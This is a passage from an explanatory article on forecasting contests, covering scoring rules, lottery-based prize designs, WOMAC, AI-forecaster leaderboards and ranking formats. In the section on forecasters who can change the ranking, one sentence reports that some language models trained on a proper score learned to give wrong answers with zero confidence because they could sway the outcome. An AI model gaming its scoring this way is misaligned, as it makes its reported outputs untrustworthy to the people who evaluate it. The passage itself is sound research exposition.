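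Hays and colleagues show that this incentive fades with enough votes, but copying is also less of a problem then. They also propose applying the caps separately within each leaderboard, so that a closed model can't lower an open-weight model's score in the open-weight category. They prove that under this rule, a company that enters each model once does best by ranking its models honestly, however few votes there are. The drawback is that two models could appear in one order on the overall leaderboard and the opposite order in a category.

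Another weakness remains if companies can add models over time. A company could enter one copy of a model, see its score, then enter another copy and rank it above the first, repeating this until a copy scored well by chance. Hays and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

### Forecasters who can change the ranking

Some language models trained on a proper score learned to give wrong answers with zero confidence, because they could affect the outcome they were forecasting. People who forecast AI rankings can sometimes affect those rankings too.

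Suppose an employee at an AI lab thinks the lab has a 40% chance of leading the leaderboard when a question closes. An honest report has an expected Brier score of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, where lower is better. If the employee can get a launch postponed until after that date, the lab's chance might fall to 10%, and reporting 10% would have an expected score of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Both reports are honest, but the employee scores better by delaying their own lab's launch. The Brier score rewards a forecaster for making the outcome more predictable, whether that makes the event more likely or less likely.

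A proper score causes trouble only when an employee can change the launch date. If they merely know the date, the score rewards them for using that knowledge, which makes the forecast more accurate.

A bettor has a more direct incentive, because a contract pays out on one outcome. At October's price of 3.5 cents, 10,000 contracts on Meta would have cost $350, ignoring the purchase's effect on the price, and paid $10,000 if Meta had finished first. Bettors can also vote on Arena. Muse Wonder had about 12,700 votes in mid-November and trailed the leader by 15 points. Closing that gap would have required raising its share of wins by about 2 percentage points, which would take roughly 570 extra votes in its favour.

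That estimate assumes that opponents are of similar strength, that voters can recognise Muse Wonder from its anonymous answers, and that Arena doesn't filter out suspicious votes. Hays and colleagues cite three studies of strategic or adversarial voting on such sites, but that doesn't mean any bettor has voted this way. The stakes can be large enough to tempt someone. Accrue's *Will OpenAI have the second best AI model* shows $336,000 of trading on Google alone in the "second best" market for December 2025.

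If a forecaster plans to vote this way, an honest report has to include the effect of their own votes. Someone who thinks Meta has a 4% chance without their votes and a 30% chance with them should report 30%. A proper score would reward that report, but it would mislead anyone who took it as an independent estimate of Meta's chances.

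## Contest designs meant to make honesty pay

Forecasters have no reason to misreport if the organiser pays them for their score under a proper scoring rule instead of for their rank. But the organiser then has to pay every entrant and doesn't know the total cost in advance.

Kilgour and Gerchak published a rule in 2004 that removes the uncertainty about the total payout. As Witkowski and colleagues describe it, each entrant receives their own score minus the average score of the others. Suppose the score is one minus the squared difference between forecast and outcome, which is the Brier score reversed so that higher is better. If three forecasters report 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 for an event that happens, they score 0.99, 0.84 and 0.51. At $100 a point, the first receives $31.50, the second receives $9 and the third pays $40.50. The payments always add up to zero, so the contest finances itself.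 The rule is also proper, as is Metaculus' peer score, which makes the same subtraction with log scores.

The rule's subtraction matters because splitting a fixed pool in proportion to scores can reward dishonest reports. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a probability of 0.5 and expects their only rival to report 1. An honest report earns 3/7 of the pool if the event happens and all of it if it doesn't, or 71% on average. Witkowski and colleagues show that a report of 0.8 earns 74% on average. That report scores badly if the event doesn't happen, but the forecaster still takes the whole pool because the rival scores zero.

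Few people would enter a contest that might send them a bill. An organiser with a fixed pool can avoid this by starting all n entrants with an equal share and adjusting from there. Entrant i's share is then

fᵢ = 1/n + (1/n)(Sᵢ − the average of the other entrants' scores),

where Sᵢ is their score. If scores lie between 0 and 1, no share is negative and the shares add up to one. Unfortunately, they are also nearly equal. Metaculus' spring 2026 bot tournament had 173 bots and a $50,000 pool, so each bot would have started with $289. One whose average Brier score was 0.10 better than its rivals' would have received $318, and no bot could have received more than $578.

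Organisers usually want a single large prize. Witkowski and colleagues doubt that Netflix's contest to predict film ratings would have drawn so much attention without a chance to win $1,000,000. One payment is also cheaper to make than hundreds, and sometimes simpler legally. Some organisers run a contest to find one person to hire.

### A lottery on every question

Witkowski and colleagues keep the formula for the shares but use each share, fᵢ, as entrant i's probability of winning the whole prize. In their Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism (ELF), a contest with one question ends in a lottery with these probabilities. With two entrants, the first wins with probability 1/2 + (S₁ − S₂)/2, where S₁ and S₂ are the entrants' scores.

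Consider again the forecaster who believes 0.70 and faces a rival who has reported 0.75:

| Report | Chance of winning if the best Brier score wins | Chance of winning under ELF |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 (honest) | 30% | 50.1% |
| 0.76 | 70% | 49.9% |
| 1 | 70% | 45.6% |

Honesty is the best strategy under ELF because an entrant's chance of winning rises linearly with their score, so the report with the best expected score also gives the best chance of winning. Attitudes to risk make no difference because there is only one prize, and cautious and reckless entrants both want the best chance of getting it.

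For a contest with many questions, the organiser holds a separate lottery on each one and gives its winner a point. The entrant with the most points takes the prize, and ties are broken at random. (Witkowski and colleagues call this version I-ELF, but later papers just call it ELF.)

Honesty is still best because an entrant's report on a question affects only who gets the point for that question. Winning the point never lowers the entrant's chance of the prize and sometimes decides it. Any extra chance of a point comes equally from every rival, so it can't help one dangerous rival at the expense of the rest. The entrant should therefore maximise the chance of each point separately, which means reporting honestly.

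This argument fails if the questions are related. Suppose two forecasters answer three questions that all depend on the same event. One believes the event has a 0.7 chance, and the other has reported 0 on all three. If the first forecaster reports 0.7 on the second and third questions, they win the point for each with probability 0.955 if the event happens and 0.255 if it doesn't. The first question decides the contest only if the forecasters split those two points, which has a 9% chance if the event happens and a 38% chance if it doesn't. So the first question matters about four times as much when the event doesn't happen, and the forecaster's best report on it is about 0.35, half their actual belief.

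The guarantee therefore requires what Witkowski and colleagues call belief independence, meaning that a forecaster's beliefs about one question don't change with the outcome of another or with rivals' reports on it. Rivals may still know more about the same question, which some earlier designs didn't allow for. Witkowski and colleagues describe a contest in which honesty is best only if entrants treat their rivals' reports as fixed. In that contest, an expert who believes the probability is 0.80 does best by reporting 0.84 when facing three rivals who are less reliable but still informative.

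If the questions are related, the organiser can draw one question at random and let its lottery decide the whole prize. Honesty is then the best strategy, however the questions are related. But with n entrants, no entrant's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, which is about 1% with 173 entrants, no matter how many questions they answer.

### What the lotteries cost

Lotteries make it harder for the better forecaster to win. Recall MacKay's perfect forecaster, who reports 0.5 on a series of toss-ups against a rival who is always off by 10 percentage points. Under ELF, the perfect forecaster wins each point with probability 0.505:

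| Questions | Perfect forecaster wins if the best Brier score wins | Perfect forecaster wins under ELF |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84% | 54% |
| 400 | 98% | 58% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 84% |

ELF needs 100 times as many questions to identify the better of these two forecasters with the same reliability. Both columns assume that forecasters report honestly, but only ELF encourages them to.

Large fields make this worse. Suppose one of 100 entrants is certain and right on all 100 questions, while the other 99 are certain and wrong every time. The perfect entrant can expect two points and each of the others about one. But the highest score among the other 99 will typically be four, so the perfect entrant has less than a 10% chance of winning. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* uses this kind of field to prove that the number of questions ELF needs grows at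 least as fast as n log n, where n is the number of entrants. The paper extends this limit to a wider class of exactly honest contests that award one point per question.

This drawback is partly unavoidable. Witkowski and colleagues study contests with two entrants and one question that reward honest forecasts, treat entrants alike, respond smoothly to their reports and always give the more accurate entrant a better chance of winning. They prove that no such contest can pick the more accurate forecaster more often than ELF does. They also prove that no such contest can judge accuracy by the log score, because its penalties have no limit and a chance of winning must lie between 0 and 1.

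Lotteries also reward people for entering more than once. Under ELF, a developer who enters ten average bots in a field of 100 has about a 10% chance of the prize, instead of 1% with a single bot. Ten identical bots are no more likely than one to have the top score, so the ordinary rule doesn't reward this. An organiser using ELF would need to enforce a limit of one entry per person much more strictly than in an ordinary contest.

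### Adding noise to the choice of winner

*Efficient Competitions* also offers a design that gives up exact honesty to find good forecasters with fewer questions. The organiser adds up each entrant's scores as usual, then draws the winner with probability proportional to

exp(η × total score),

where η is a small number that the organiser chooses. If η is near zero, the draw is almost even. If it is large, the highest total almost always wins. A close relative adds random noise to each total and gives the prize to the highest result.

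In an ordinary contest, a tiny change in one report can move the whole prize from one entrant to another. In this design, the chance of winning rises smoothly with an entrant's total score. One question can change that total by at most one point, and over so small a range the chance rises almost in a straight line, so a proper score works nearly as intended. Monroe and colleagues' result about evenly matched pairs relied on the same fact, but it required the entrants to be uncertain about the gap between their scores, whereas here the organiser supplies the uncertainty.

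The paper proves that, for η below 1/4, any report more than 4η from the forecaster's belief is worse than some closer report, whatever the rivals submit. With η = 0.01, no one should misreport by more than 0.04, and even this bound is conservative. With two entrants, the value of an extra point differs by at most about 2% between a question's two outcomes, so no misreport larger than about 0.005 can help.

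This guarantee is stronger than ensuring that entrants gain nothing by misreporting. An organiser could achieve that by choosing the winner almost entirely at random, but entrants would then have little reason to report anything in particular. The paper instead limits how far reports can be from entrants' beliefs, so readers can use the reported probabilities.

This design, too, is less reliable at picking the best forecaster. With η = 0.01, an entrant who leads a single rival by 100 points has a 73% chance of winning the prize. MacKay's perfect forecaster would need about 10,000 questions to build that lead.

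The paper's theorems give numbers of questions that are enough to choose a good forecaster. For a 95% chance that the winner's accuracy is within 0.1 of the best entrant's, they come to roughly:

| Entrants | Best score wins, everyone honest | ELF | Noisy choice of winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,100 | 30,000 | 120,000 |
| 100 | 1,500 | 440,000 | 170,000 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,600,000 | 210,000 |

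The number of events the noisy design needs grows with log n, where n is the number of entrants. The same is true of the ordinary rule when entrants are honest, and the paper proves that no contest can improve on that rate. It concludes that there is "no price of strategic behavior", but this ignores constant factors. The noisy design's guarantee requires 200 log(2n/δ)/ε² events, where ε is the permitted gap in accuracy and δ is the permitted chance of failure. With honest entrants, the ordinary rule requires 2 log(n/δ)/ε², about a hundredth as many. With fewer than about 40 entrants, even ELF's guarantee requires fewer events than the noisy design's.

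The numbers in the table are upper limits from proofs, and real contests might need far fewer questions. But 0.1 is a very loose target. Accuracy here is one minus the average squared distance from the true probabilities, so a forecaster who is wrong by 31 percentage points on every question is still within 0.1 of a perfect one. Tightening the target to 0.01 multiplies every number in the table by 100. For comparison, Metaculus' spring tournament had 297 questions.

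The theorem also assumes that forecasters consider the questions independent and treat rivals' reports as fixed, so unlike ELF's guarantee, it doesn't cover someone who thinks a rival knows more about a question. Because honesty is only approximate, entrants may still waste time looking for small gains from misreporting. The organiser can discourage this by lowering η, but then needs more questions to find a good forecaster.

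### Scoring entrants against their best peers

Both designs add luck to a contest that already depends heavily on it. *WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) instead tries to remove some, because it attributes the incentive problem to noisy outcomes. If an event with a true probability of 0.05 happens, a forecaster who reported 0.06 gets a Brier penalty of 0.88. If the organiser had compared the report with a good estimate of the true probability, such as 0.04, the penalty would have been 0.0004.

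WOMAC stands for "Wisdom of the Most Accurate Crowd". To score one entrant on one question, the organiser:

1. sets aside that entrant's forecasts and that question's outcome;
2. uses the other questions to learn which combination of the other entrants' forecasts best fits what happened;
3. applies that combination to the others' forecasts on the question, which gives a reference probability;
4. penalises the entrant by the squared distance between their report and the reference.

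The organiser repeats this for every entrant and question, and the entrant with the lowest total penalty wins. Most contests have more entrants than questions, which makes it hard to learn a separate weight for each person. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore prefer a plain average of the forecasts from the entrants with the best Brier scores. In their data, averaging roughly the top 5% worked best, though the exact cut-off made little difference.

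The main theorem concerns an ideal contest in which the organiser knows the true probabilities and scores entrants against them. If everyone else is honest, an entrant has the best chance of winning by being honest too. The proof compares two reports, one closer to the entrant's own estimate than the other. For every true value at which only the farther report would win, there is a mirror-image value at which only the closer one would. The entrant thinks the mirror-image value is more likely, so the closer report gives a better chance of winning.

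This symmetry requires strong assumptions. Entrants' errors must be independent of each other, symmetric around the truth and distributed in the same way whatever the true value is. Each entrant must also consider a value less likely to be the truth the farther it is from their own estimate. Normally distributed errors fit these assumptions if entrants start with no view about which values are likely. Probabilities can't fit them exactly because they are limited to between 0 and 1, so the theorem has to be applied to log odds, which have no limits.

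According to a second theorem, the best forecaster is more likely to win when the reference is less noisy. If MacKay's pair are scored against the true probabilities, the perfect forecaster has a penalty of zero on every question and the rival has 0.01, so one question is enough to separate them.

### Results on real forecasts

Srinivasan and colleagues tested WOMAC on two sets of yes-or-no forecasts. The first, from the 2023 contest run by the blog Astral Codex Ten, had 50 questions and 1,683 people who answered them all. The second, from IARPA's Hybrid Forecasting Competition, had 58 questions and 304 active forecasters. They repeatedly drew between 5 and 40 questions at random, scored everyone on them by WOMAC and by the Brier score, and checked which score better predicted Brier scores on ten other questions.

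WOMAC predicted better in both data sets, although the gain was smaller in the second. Its advantage shrank with more questions, which makes sense because luck then affects the Brier score less too. Cutting the Astral Codex Ten field to as few as 100 people barely changed the results.

This is good evidence that WOMAC measures skill more efficiently across a whole field, but weaker evidence that it picks the right winner. A score can correlate better across 1,683 people just by separating bad forecasters from average ones. The test also can't show whether WOMAC encourages honesty, as Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge, because the forecasters weren't competing under it.

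### Does WOMAC reward honesty?

Nobody has proved that WOMAC rewards honest forecasting. Srinivasan and colleagues say that the full mechanism is too complicated for them to analyse its incentives directly, and the theorem about true probabilities doesn't automatically apply to an estimate built from rivals' forecasts. WOMAC also picks its winner without randomness, and Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest that does this can make honesty strictly best for every belief. The most anyone could show is that honesty is an equilibrium under certain beliefs.

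The biggest worry is an entrant who is right when everyone else is wrong. Suppose an entrant has good private evidence that an event has a 0.9 chance, but expects the best of their peers to average 0.3. Reporting 0.9 brings a penalty of about 0.36, and reporting 0.3 brings almost none. The penalty on a question doesn't depend on that question's outcome. The entrant therefore minimizes their expected penalty by reporting the average they expect from the best peers, which equals their own belief only if they expect those peers to agree with them.

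Srinivasan and colleagues reply that WOMAC is unlikely to become a game of guessing what others will say, because real outcomes determine which peers count. Entrants can expect those peers to be accurate, so guessing their average should lead to a similar report to guessing the truth. This is a reasonable answer if everyone sees much the same evidence and differs only by random error. It doesn't apply to entrants with private evidence, whose forecasts are often the ones an organiser most wants. It is also less convincing for contests between bots, since many of them may run the same language model and make the same mistakes.

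### Why organisers still use the ordinary rule

In 2025 Srinivasan and colleagues knew of no meaningful competition that had used ELF or the noisy choice of winner. They think one important reason is that both designs rely on randomness. That seems plausible, because it would be hard to tell the entrant with the best score that they had lost a draw to someone in 40th place, and entrants would have to trust that the draw was fair. Complexity probably isn't what deters organisers from using ELF, since Witkowski and colleagues say an organiser could run it in a spreadsheet.

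There is little sign that this has changed. Metaculus' 2026 tournaments divide the prize pool by a fixed formula, with no lottery. WOMAC avoids the lottery too, but entrants can't check their scores as easily as Brier scores, and they have to accept that being right about an event may not help them.

A simpler lottery might be easier to accept. Witkowski and colleagues point out that in a prediction market with play money, an organiser can draw one winner with probability proportional to each trader's balance. Traders do best by maximising their expected balance, because the total is fixed as long as no money leaves the market through fees or withdrawals. Each unit of play money works like a raffle ticket, so traders would probably find the system familiar.

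### Leaderboards for AI forecasters

Benchmarks for AI forecasters often have no prize, but they publish rankings. In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) describe a benchmark that their company, Devnull, runs on a public blockchain. AI agents give probabilities for questions from Polymarket. Each agent submits a coded version of its forecasts and reveals the forecasts themselves only after the deadline, so rivals can't copy or react to them.

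The benchmark reports a Brier score and an "Alpha Score", which is the Brier score of Polymarket's price minus the agent's own. A positive Alpha Score means the agent forecast more accurately than the market. The Brier score is proper, and so is the Alpha Score, because an agent that doesn't trade can't affect the market's score. The Alpha Score works like Kilgour and Gerchak's rule, with the market in place of the other entrants.

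Nechepurenko and Shuvalov conclude that the benchmark is incentive compatible. That is true for a developer who wants the best expected score, but not for one who wants to finish first. They expect developers to use these records to sell their agents, and a buyer may care a great deal about which agent came first.

Their own calculations suggest that luck will strongly affect the ranking. Detecting an average advantage of 0.02 over the market takes about 350 predictions, and an advantage of 0.01 takes about 1,400. They haven't yet published live results, but in a simulation with 350 predictions per agent, the top three had Alpha Scores of 0.0049, 0.0041 and 0.0034, each with a standard error of about 0.0036.

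A developer with no forecasting skill could exploit this. An agent that copies the market's price always has an Alpha of zero. If it instead randomly forecasts 7 percentage points above or below the price, on questions that the market correctly prices at 50%, its expected Alpha falls to −0.0049, but it gains some chance of a high score. After 140 predictions, the minimum that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov recommend before ranking agents, it has about a 5% chance of beating the simulated leader's 0.0049. If the developer enters ten such agents, the chance that at least one does is about 43%. After 350 predictions, a single agent's chance drops to 0.4%.

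Anyone with an Ethereum address can register an agent, and the limit on submissions applies to each agent, not each developer. A developer with ten agents can therefore advertise the best one and never mention the others, much as AI companies did with unreleased models on Arena. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov say that an agent's record "cannot be selectively reported", but that doesn't prevent developers from choosing which agents to report.

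They also suggest a future version that counts only questions where an agent clearly disagrees with the market. This would weaken the benchmark's incentives even for developers who care only about their score. Suppose a question counts only if the agent's forecast is at least 10 percentage points from the market's price, and an agent with an average Alpha of 0.02 believes 0.62 when the price is 0.50. An honest report has an expected Alpha of 0.0144, which would pull the average down. The agent does better by reporting 0.59 so that the question doesn't count.

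## Scores that make an honest ranking forecast pay

Even an organiser who pays forecasters for their own scores has to ask a question that they can answer honestly and that a proper score can grade. For rankings there are several ways to do this, and some ask much more of the forecaster than others:

| What the forecaster reports | Numbers needed, three labs | Numbers needed, ten labs | Score that rewards honesty | What a reader can't recover |
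|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of every order | 5 | 3,628,799 | Log score | Nothing |
| Strengths in a model of orders | 2 | 9 | Log score, if the belief fits the model | Beliefs that don't fit |
| Probability of every place for every lab | 4 | 81 | Ranked probability score | How the labs' places go together |
| Probability for every pair of labs | 3 | 45 | Brier score | Each lab's chance of winning |
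| The two likeliest winners, with probabilities | 2 | 2 | Padded Brier score | Everything else about the order |
| One order | None | None | Depends on the summary | All the probabilities |

These counts leave out any number that follows from the others, such as the last probability in a set that adds up to 100%.

### Probabilities for whole orders

Waghmare and Ziegel explain that the log score is strictly proper for any finite set of outcomes. The possible final orders are a finite set, so this holds for them too. The forecaster gives each order a probability, and a reader can add these to find the probability of any result that depends on the order. For example, A's chance of winning is the total probability of the orders that start with A.

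Assigning a probability to every possible order is manageable for three labs but not for ten. The log score also gives no credit for near misses. If the final order is A, B, C, probability placed on A, C, B counts no more than probability placed on C, B, A.

Statisticians reduce the work with models that generate all the probabilities from a few numbers. The Plackett–Luce model gives each lab a positive strength. A lab's chance of finishing first is its strength divided by the total, and the same rule applied to the remaining labs gives the chances for second place. If labs A, B and C have strengths of 5, 3 and 2, the order A, B, C has probability 5/10 × 3/5 = 0.30. The Mallows model gives each order a probability proportional to e^(−λd), where d is the number of pairs of labs it ranks differently from a chosen central order and λ controls how quickly the probabilities fall as d increases.

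*Learning Rich Rankings* (2023) points out that both models centre on a single order. That is a serious restriction for a forecaster who gives probability 0.60 to A, B, C and 0.40 to B, C, A. The reports with the best expected log score that each model allows are:

| Order | Belief | Best Plackett–Luce report | Best Mallows report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60% | 25% | 43% |
| B, C, A | 40% | 16% | 8% |
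| B, A, C | 0% | 37% | 19% |
| A, C, B | 0% | 7% | 19% |
| C, A, B | 0% | 6% | 8% |
| C, B, A | 0% | 9% | 3% |

Under the Plackett–Luce model, the most likely order becomes B, A, C, which the forecaster is certain won't happen, and B replaces A as the favourite to win. The Mallows model keeps A as the favourite but cuts the chance of B, C, A from 40% to 8%. The log score is still proper, but the forecaster can't submit an honest report in this format.

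In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) found that popular models for predicting rankings are often poorly calibrated. They also proved that a model, even a Plackett–Luce or Mallows model, can be calibrated on parts of a ranking, such as pairs, without being calibrated on complete orders. Checking the pairs therefore isn't enough to show that the probabilities of complete orders are right.

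### Probabilities for each place

A forecaster can instead give each lab a probability of finishing first, second, third and so on. The usual score for this is the ranked probability score, where "ranked" refers to the natural order of the outcomes, not to a ranking of forecasts or forecasters.

Let Fₖ be the reported probability that a lab finishes in place k or better, and let Oₖ be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. With K places, the lab's score is

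(F₁ − O₁)² + (F₂ − O₂)² + … + (F₍K₋₁₎ − O₍K₋₁₎)²,

and lower is better. The sum stops at K − 1 because every lab is certain to finish in last place or better. Many users divide the total by K − 1, which doesn't affect incentives.

Each term is the Brier score for a yes-or-no event, such as "first" or "second or better". An honest forecast gives the best expected value for every term, and therefore for the total. With only two places, there is one term, so the score is the Brier score, as *Pre-game paired-comparison modeling of professional League of Legends map outcomes* (2026) notes.

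In the belief above, A finishes first with probability 0.60 and third with probability 0.40. An honest forecaster therefore reports F₁ = F₂ = 0.60:

| Report for lab A | Score if A is first | Score if A is third | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% first, 40% third | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Certainly first | 0 | 2 | 0.80 |
| Certainly second | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The Spearman score rewards placing A second, between its two possible places, but here that is the worst of the three reports.

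This score also gives credit for near misses, but it doesn't reward dishonest forecasts as FluSight's multibin score did. The flu team that considers weeks 3, 4 and 5 equally likely has an expected penalty of 0.67 if it claims to be certain of week 4, compared with 0.44 if it forecasts honestly.

Researchers disagree about whether a forecast should get credit for probability it put on outcomes close to the actual one. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (Wheatcroft, 2019) discusses an example from Constantinou and Fenton, who favour the ranked probability score. One forecast gives 57% to a home win, 33% to a draw and 10% to an away win, and another gives 60%, 20% and 20%. If the home team wins, the first forecast gets the better ranked probability score (0.195 to 0.200), although it gave a home win less probability. Wheatcroft objects that nobody can say which forecast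 was better without knowing the match's true probabilities. In his simulations, the log score identified perfect forecasts faster than either the ranked probability score or the Brier score. That is a reason to prefer the log score for telling forecasters apart quickly, but it has no advantage in keeping them honest, because all three scores are proper.

*Evaluating one-shot tournament predictions* (Ekstrøm, Ley and colleagues, 2019) extends the ranked probability score to whole tournaments by averaging it over the teams. Teams can share places, so a forecast needs fewer categories. The 2018 football World Cup had 32 teams but needed only seven categories, from first place to elimination in the group stage. An organiser can also give more weight to the top places. The score stays proper because the weights are fixed in advance and apply to the cut-offs between places, whereas doubling the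 penalty only when an event happens makes the Brier score improper.

In one example, a forecaster is certain which of four teams will come first and second, but those two finish the other way round. The forecaster scores 0.25, worse than the 0.219 for giving every team the same chance of each place. A more cautious forecaster with the same favourites scores 0.213.

Place probabilities don't show how the labs' places depend on each other. Suppose a forecaster reports that each of three labs has a one-third chance of each place. That same report is consistent with different beliefs about how likely A is to beat B. The forecaster might think the three equally likely orders are A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, in which case A beats B with probability two thirds. Or they might think the orders are A, C, B; C, B, A; and B, A, C, in which case A beats B with probability one third.

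### The M6 forecasting challenge

The forecasting part of the M6 finance competition used the ranked probability score. *The M6 forecasting competition* explains that every four weeks, teams gave the probability that each of 100 assets would land in each fifth of the ranking by return. They therefore gave five numbers per asset instead of a probability for each of the roughly 10¹⁵⁸ possible orders of the 100 assets. The organisers divided each asset's score by five and averaged the results over the assets and four-week periods.

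A team that gave every asset a 20% chance of finishing in each fifth scored 0.16, which was the benchmark. Exactly 20 assets finish in each fifth when there are no ties, so this forecast scores 0.16 whatever the market does. A team that picked one fifth at random for each asset and claimed to be certain would have had an expected score of 0.32, so overconfidence was heavily penalized.

Only 38 of the 163 teams that entered from the start beat the benchmark over the year, and only three beat it in all 12 months. Some of the others had stopped trying, as 39 teams submitted once at the beginning and never updated. But the benchmark was hard to beat even for people who kept working. In *Never Have I Ever ... Won M6 competition?*, the entrant Mashlakov describes trying several kinds of model before beating it in the last quarter. When he tested that last model on the whole year, it scored about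 0.1576, an improvement of 1.5% on knowing nothing. He says this would have put it in the top ten.

The contest scored forecasts with strictly proper scoring rules, as the International Institute of Forecasters had announced. But the prizes went to the top-ranked teams, which brought back the incentives to forecast dishonestly that a proper score removes, especially because the leaders' scores were so close.

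### Pairs and short lists

For each pair of labs, an organiser can ask for the probability that one finishes ahead of the other and grade the answer with the Brier score. The total of these scores is proper even if the results are related, whereas AUC can then reward a dishonest ranking.

The probabilities a forecaster gives for each pair don't show who is likely to win. Suppose one forecaster thinks the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A are equally likely, and another thinks B, A, C and C, A, B are equally likely. For every pair, both forecasters say each contestant has a one-half chance of ranking above the other, but the first is certain that B won't win and the second gives B an even chance of winning.

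Pairwise answers can also contradict each other. Suppose a forecaster gives probability 0.9 to each of three outcomes: A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. At most two of these can happen in any ranking, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 2, but the forecaster's add up to 2.7. The Brier score discourages such answers, but an organiser may still receive them from careless people or from language models that answer each pair separately.

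An organiser who mainly cares about the most likely outcomes may need only a short list of them. Resin (2023), in *From Classification Accuracy to Proper Scoring Rules*, studies lists of the k most likely outcomes with a probability for each. To compute what Resin calls a padded score, the organiser spreads the remaining probability equally over the unlisted outcomes and applies an ordinary proper score to the result.

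Suppose a forecaster thinks that A has a 50% chance of finishing first among ten labs, B 30%, C 10% and the other seven 10% between them. The organiser asks for two names:

| Report | Probability given to each other lab | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| A 50%, B 30% | 2.5% | 0.655 |
| A 60%, B 30% | 1.25% | 0.666 |
| A 50%, C 10% | 5% | 0.720 |

An honest forecast gets the best expected score for two reasons. First, once the forecaster has chosen which labs to list, every unlisted lab gets the same probability, so only their combined chance affects the expected score, and the forecaster does best under the Brier score by reporting the listed probabilities truthfully. Second, the expected score of a truthful list is one minus the sum of the squared padded probabilities, and lower scores are better. Listing the likeliest labs makes that sum as large as possible because it leaves the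 least probability to spread over the unlisted labs.

One loophole lets a forecaster improve the expected score by listing a less likely outcome in place of a more likely one. Suppose the forecaster believes four outcomes have probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, and lists the first and last with their probabilities. The scoring method splits the remaining 0.4 equally between the other two, which matches the forecaster's full belief. This list has an expected Brier score of 0.660, compared with 0.665 for an honest list of the two most likely outcomes (lower is better). Resin closes the loophole by treating a list as invalid if any outcome on it has a lower probability than the equal split gives each unlisted outcome. The organiser removes the least likely entries until the list is valid, scores what remains and adds a penalty.

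A short list of probabilities can score almost as well as a full one. For five outcomes with probabilities 0.50, 0.44, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the expected Brier score is 1.00 if the forecaster names the favourite as a certainty, 0.688 if they give its true probability, 0.587 if they give the top two probabilities and 0.586 if they give all five. Resin's proof covers any finite set of outcomes, so the entries could also be complete rankings. A forecaster could then report "60% for A, B, C and 40% for B, C, A" exactly, without fitting a Plackett–Luce or Mallows model.

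### When the organiser wants only an order

Sometimes the organiser wants an order without probabilities, perhaps to decide which applications to read first. The organiser then has to name the summary in the question, such as the order by average place, and use a score that is consistent for it.

### When no outcome will settle the order

All these scores need a result to compare with the forecast, but there may never be one when judges rank essays, research papers or chatbot answers by quality. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes paying each judge for agreeing with the others.

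For every pair of items and every other judge, a judge gains a point if they put the pair in the same order and loses a point if they don't. With M items, the payment from one peer is

M(M − 1)/2 − 2d,

where d is the number of pairs they order differently. For three items it is 3 if the rankings match, 1 if they differ on one pair and −3 if one is the reverse of the other. This is the Kendall score with a peer's ranking in place of the outcome. A variant lets each judge rank only some of the items and compares them with one randomly chosen peer, and the method also works for tiers such as accept, borderline and reject.

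Paying for agreement can easily encourage people to say what they expect others to say. Chen and colleagues prove that it encourages honesty here if the judges' information meets several conditions:

- Before anyone looks at the items, no item is more likely than another to be good.
- Judges' errors are independent of each other once the true quality is fixed, and don't depend on which item is which.
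- If we take any set of impressions that puts two items in the right order and swap the impressions of those two, the result is less likely than the original.

A judge who ranks one item above another should then expect each honest peer to agree more often than not. If the chance of agreement is 60%, the judge earns an average of 0.2 points for reporting the honest order and loses an average of 0.2 for reversing it. Several standard models meet the conditions, including the Mallows model and the Thurstone model, in which each judge sees every item's true quality plus a normally distributed error.

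Chen and colleagues also prove that honesty is "stochastically dominant", meaning that an honest judge is at least as likely as a dishonest one to reach any target payment, and more likely to reach some. Honesty is therefore best whether a judge is cautious, reckless, or only needs a minimum score to be rehired. The proof starts with a dishonest ranking and swaps neighbouring items one pair at a time until the ranking is honest. Each swap changes only one comparison with each peer and never lowers the chance of reaching any target. The guarantee doesn't cover a prize for the highest payment, because winning that also depends on how much the other judges earn.

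It also assumes that the other judges are honest. If all the judges agree to rank the items alphabetically, they receive the maximum payment. Chen and colleagues suggest shuffling and relabelling the items separately for each judge, so that nobody can coordinate on names or positions. They prove that honesty then gives the highest expected payment, tied only with everyone submitting their ranking in reverse.

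In simulations with 25 judges and 30 items, honest rankings earned more than random, partly shuffled, fixed or reversed ones, as the theory predicts. Chen and colleagues then used real people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, which might not meet the theory's conditions. The real rankings generally earned more than the altered ones, though not at every target payment, and average payments fell as the researchers scrambled a ranking further.

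The sushi test is weak evidence about incentives because the participants weren't paid under this system and the fixed ranking in the test came from outside the data. A strategic judge would submit the order they expected to be most popular. Someone with unusual tastes would probably earn more that way than by answering honestly.

The guarantee fails in different ways depending on which condition breaks. Chen and colleagues prove that if the swap condition fails, there is always a case where judges do better by reversing part of their ranking. Suppose a judge's impression of a pair is right only 40% of the time and the peer is always right. Reporting the impression loses 0.2 points on average, and reversing it gains 0.2. But a judge who knows their impression is usually wrong also believes the reversed order is correct, so the payment arguably rewards their real belief and penalises only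 the raw impression.

Reputation is a more worrying problem. Suppose most judges rank papers by their authors' universities, but one judge reads them carefully and finds that a famous group's paper is worse than an unknown group's. If each peer has only a 30% chance of agreeing, the judge loses an average of 0.4 points per peer by reporting the honest order and gains 0.4 by following the crowd. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method works less well when judges can coordinate on such "cheap signals". An organiser can hide authors' names, but not the names of AI labs when the question is which lab is best. Peer agreement is therefore a poor substitute for a real outcome when there will be one.

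### A format for three labs

For a question about the final order of three labs, it is best to ask for the probabilities of all six orders. This takes only one more number than the place probabilities and lets a reader calculate all the other summaries. The question should name the leaderboard and the closing time, and say how to break ties so that exactly one of the six orders will come true.

People will probably find it easier to answer in two steps: who will finish first, and who will finish second if that happens? For example:

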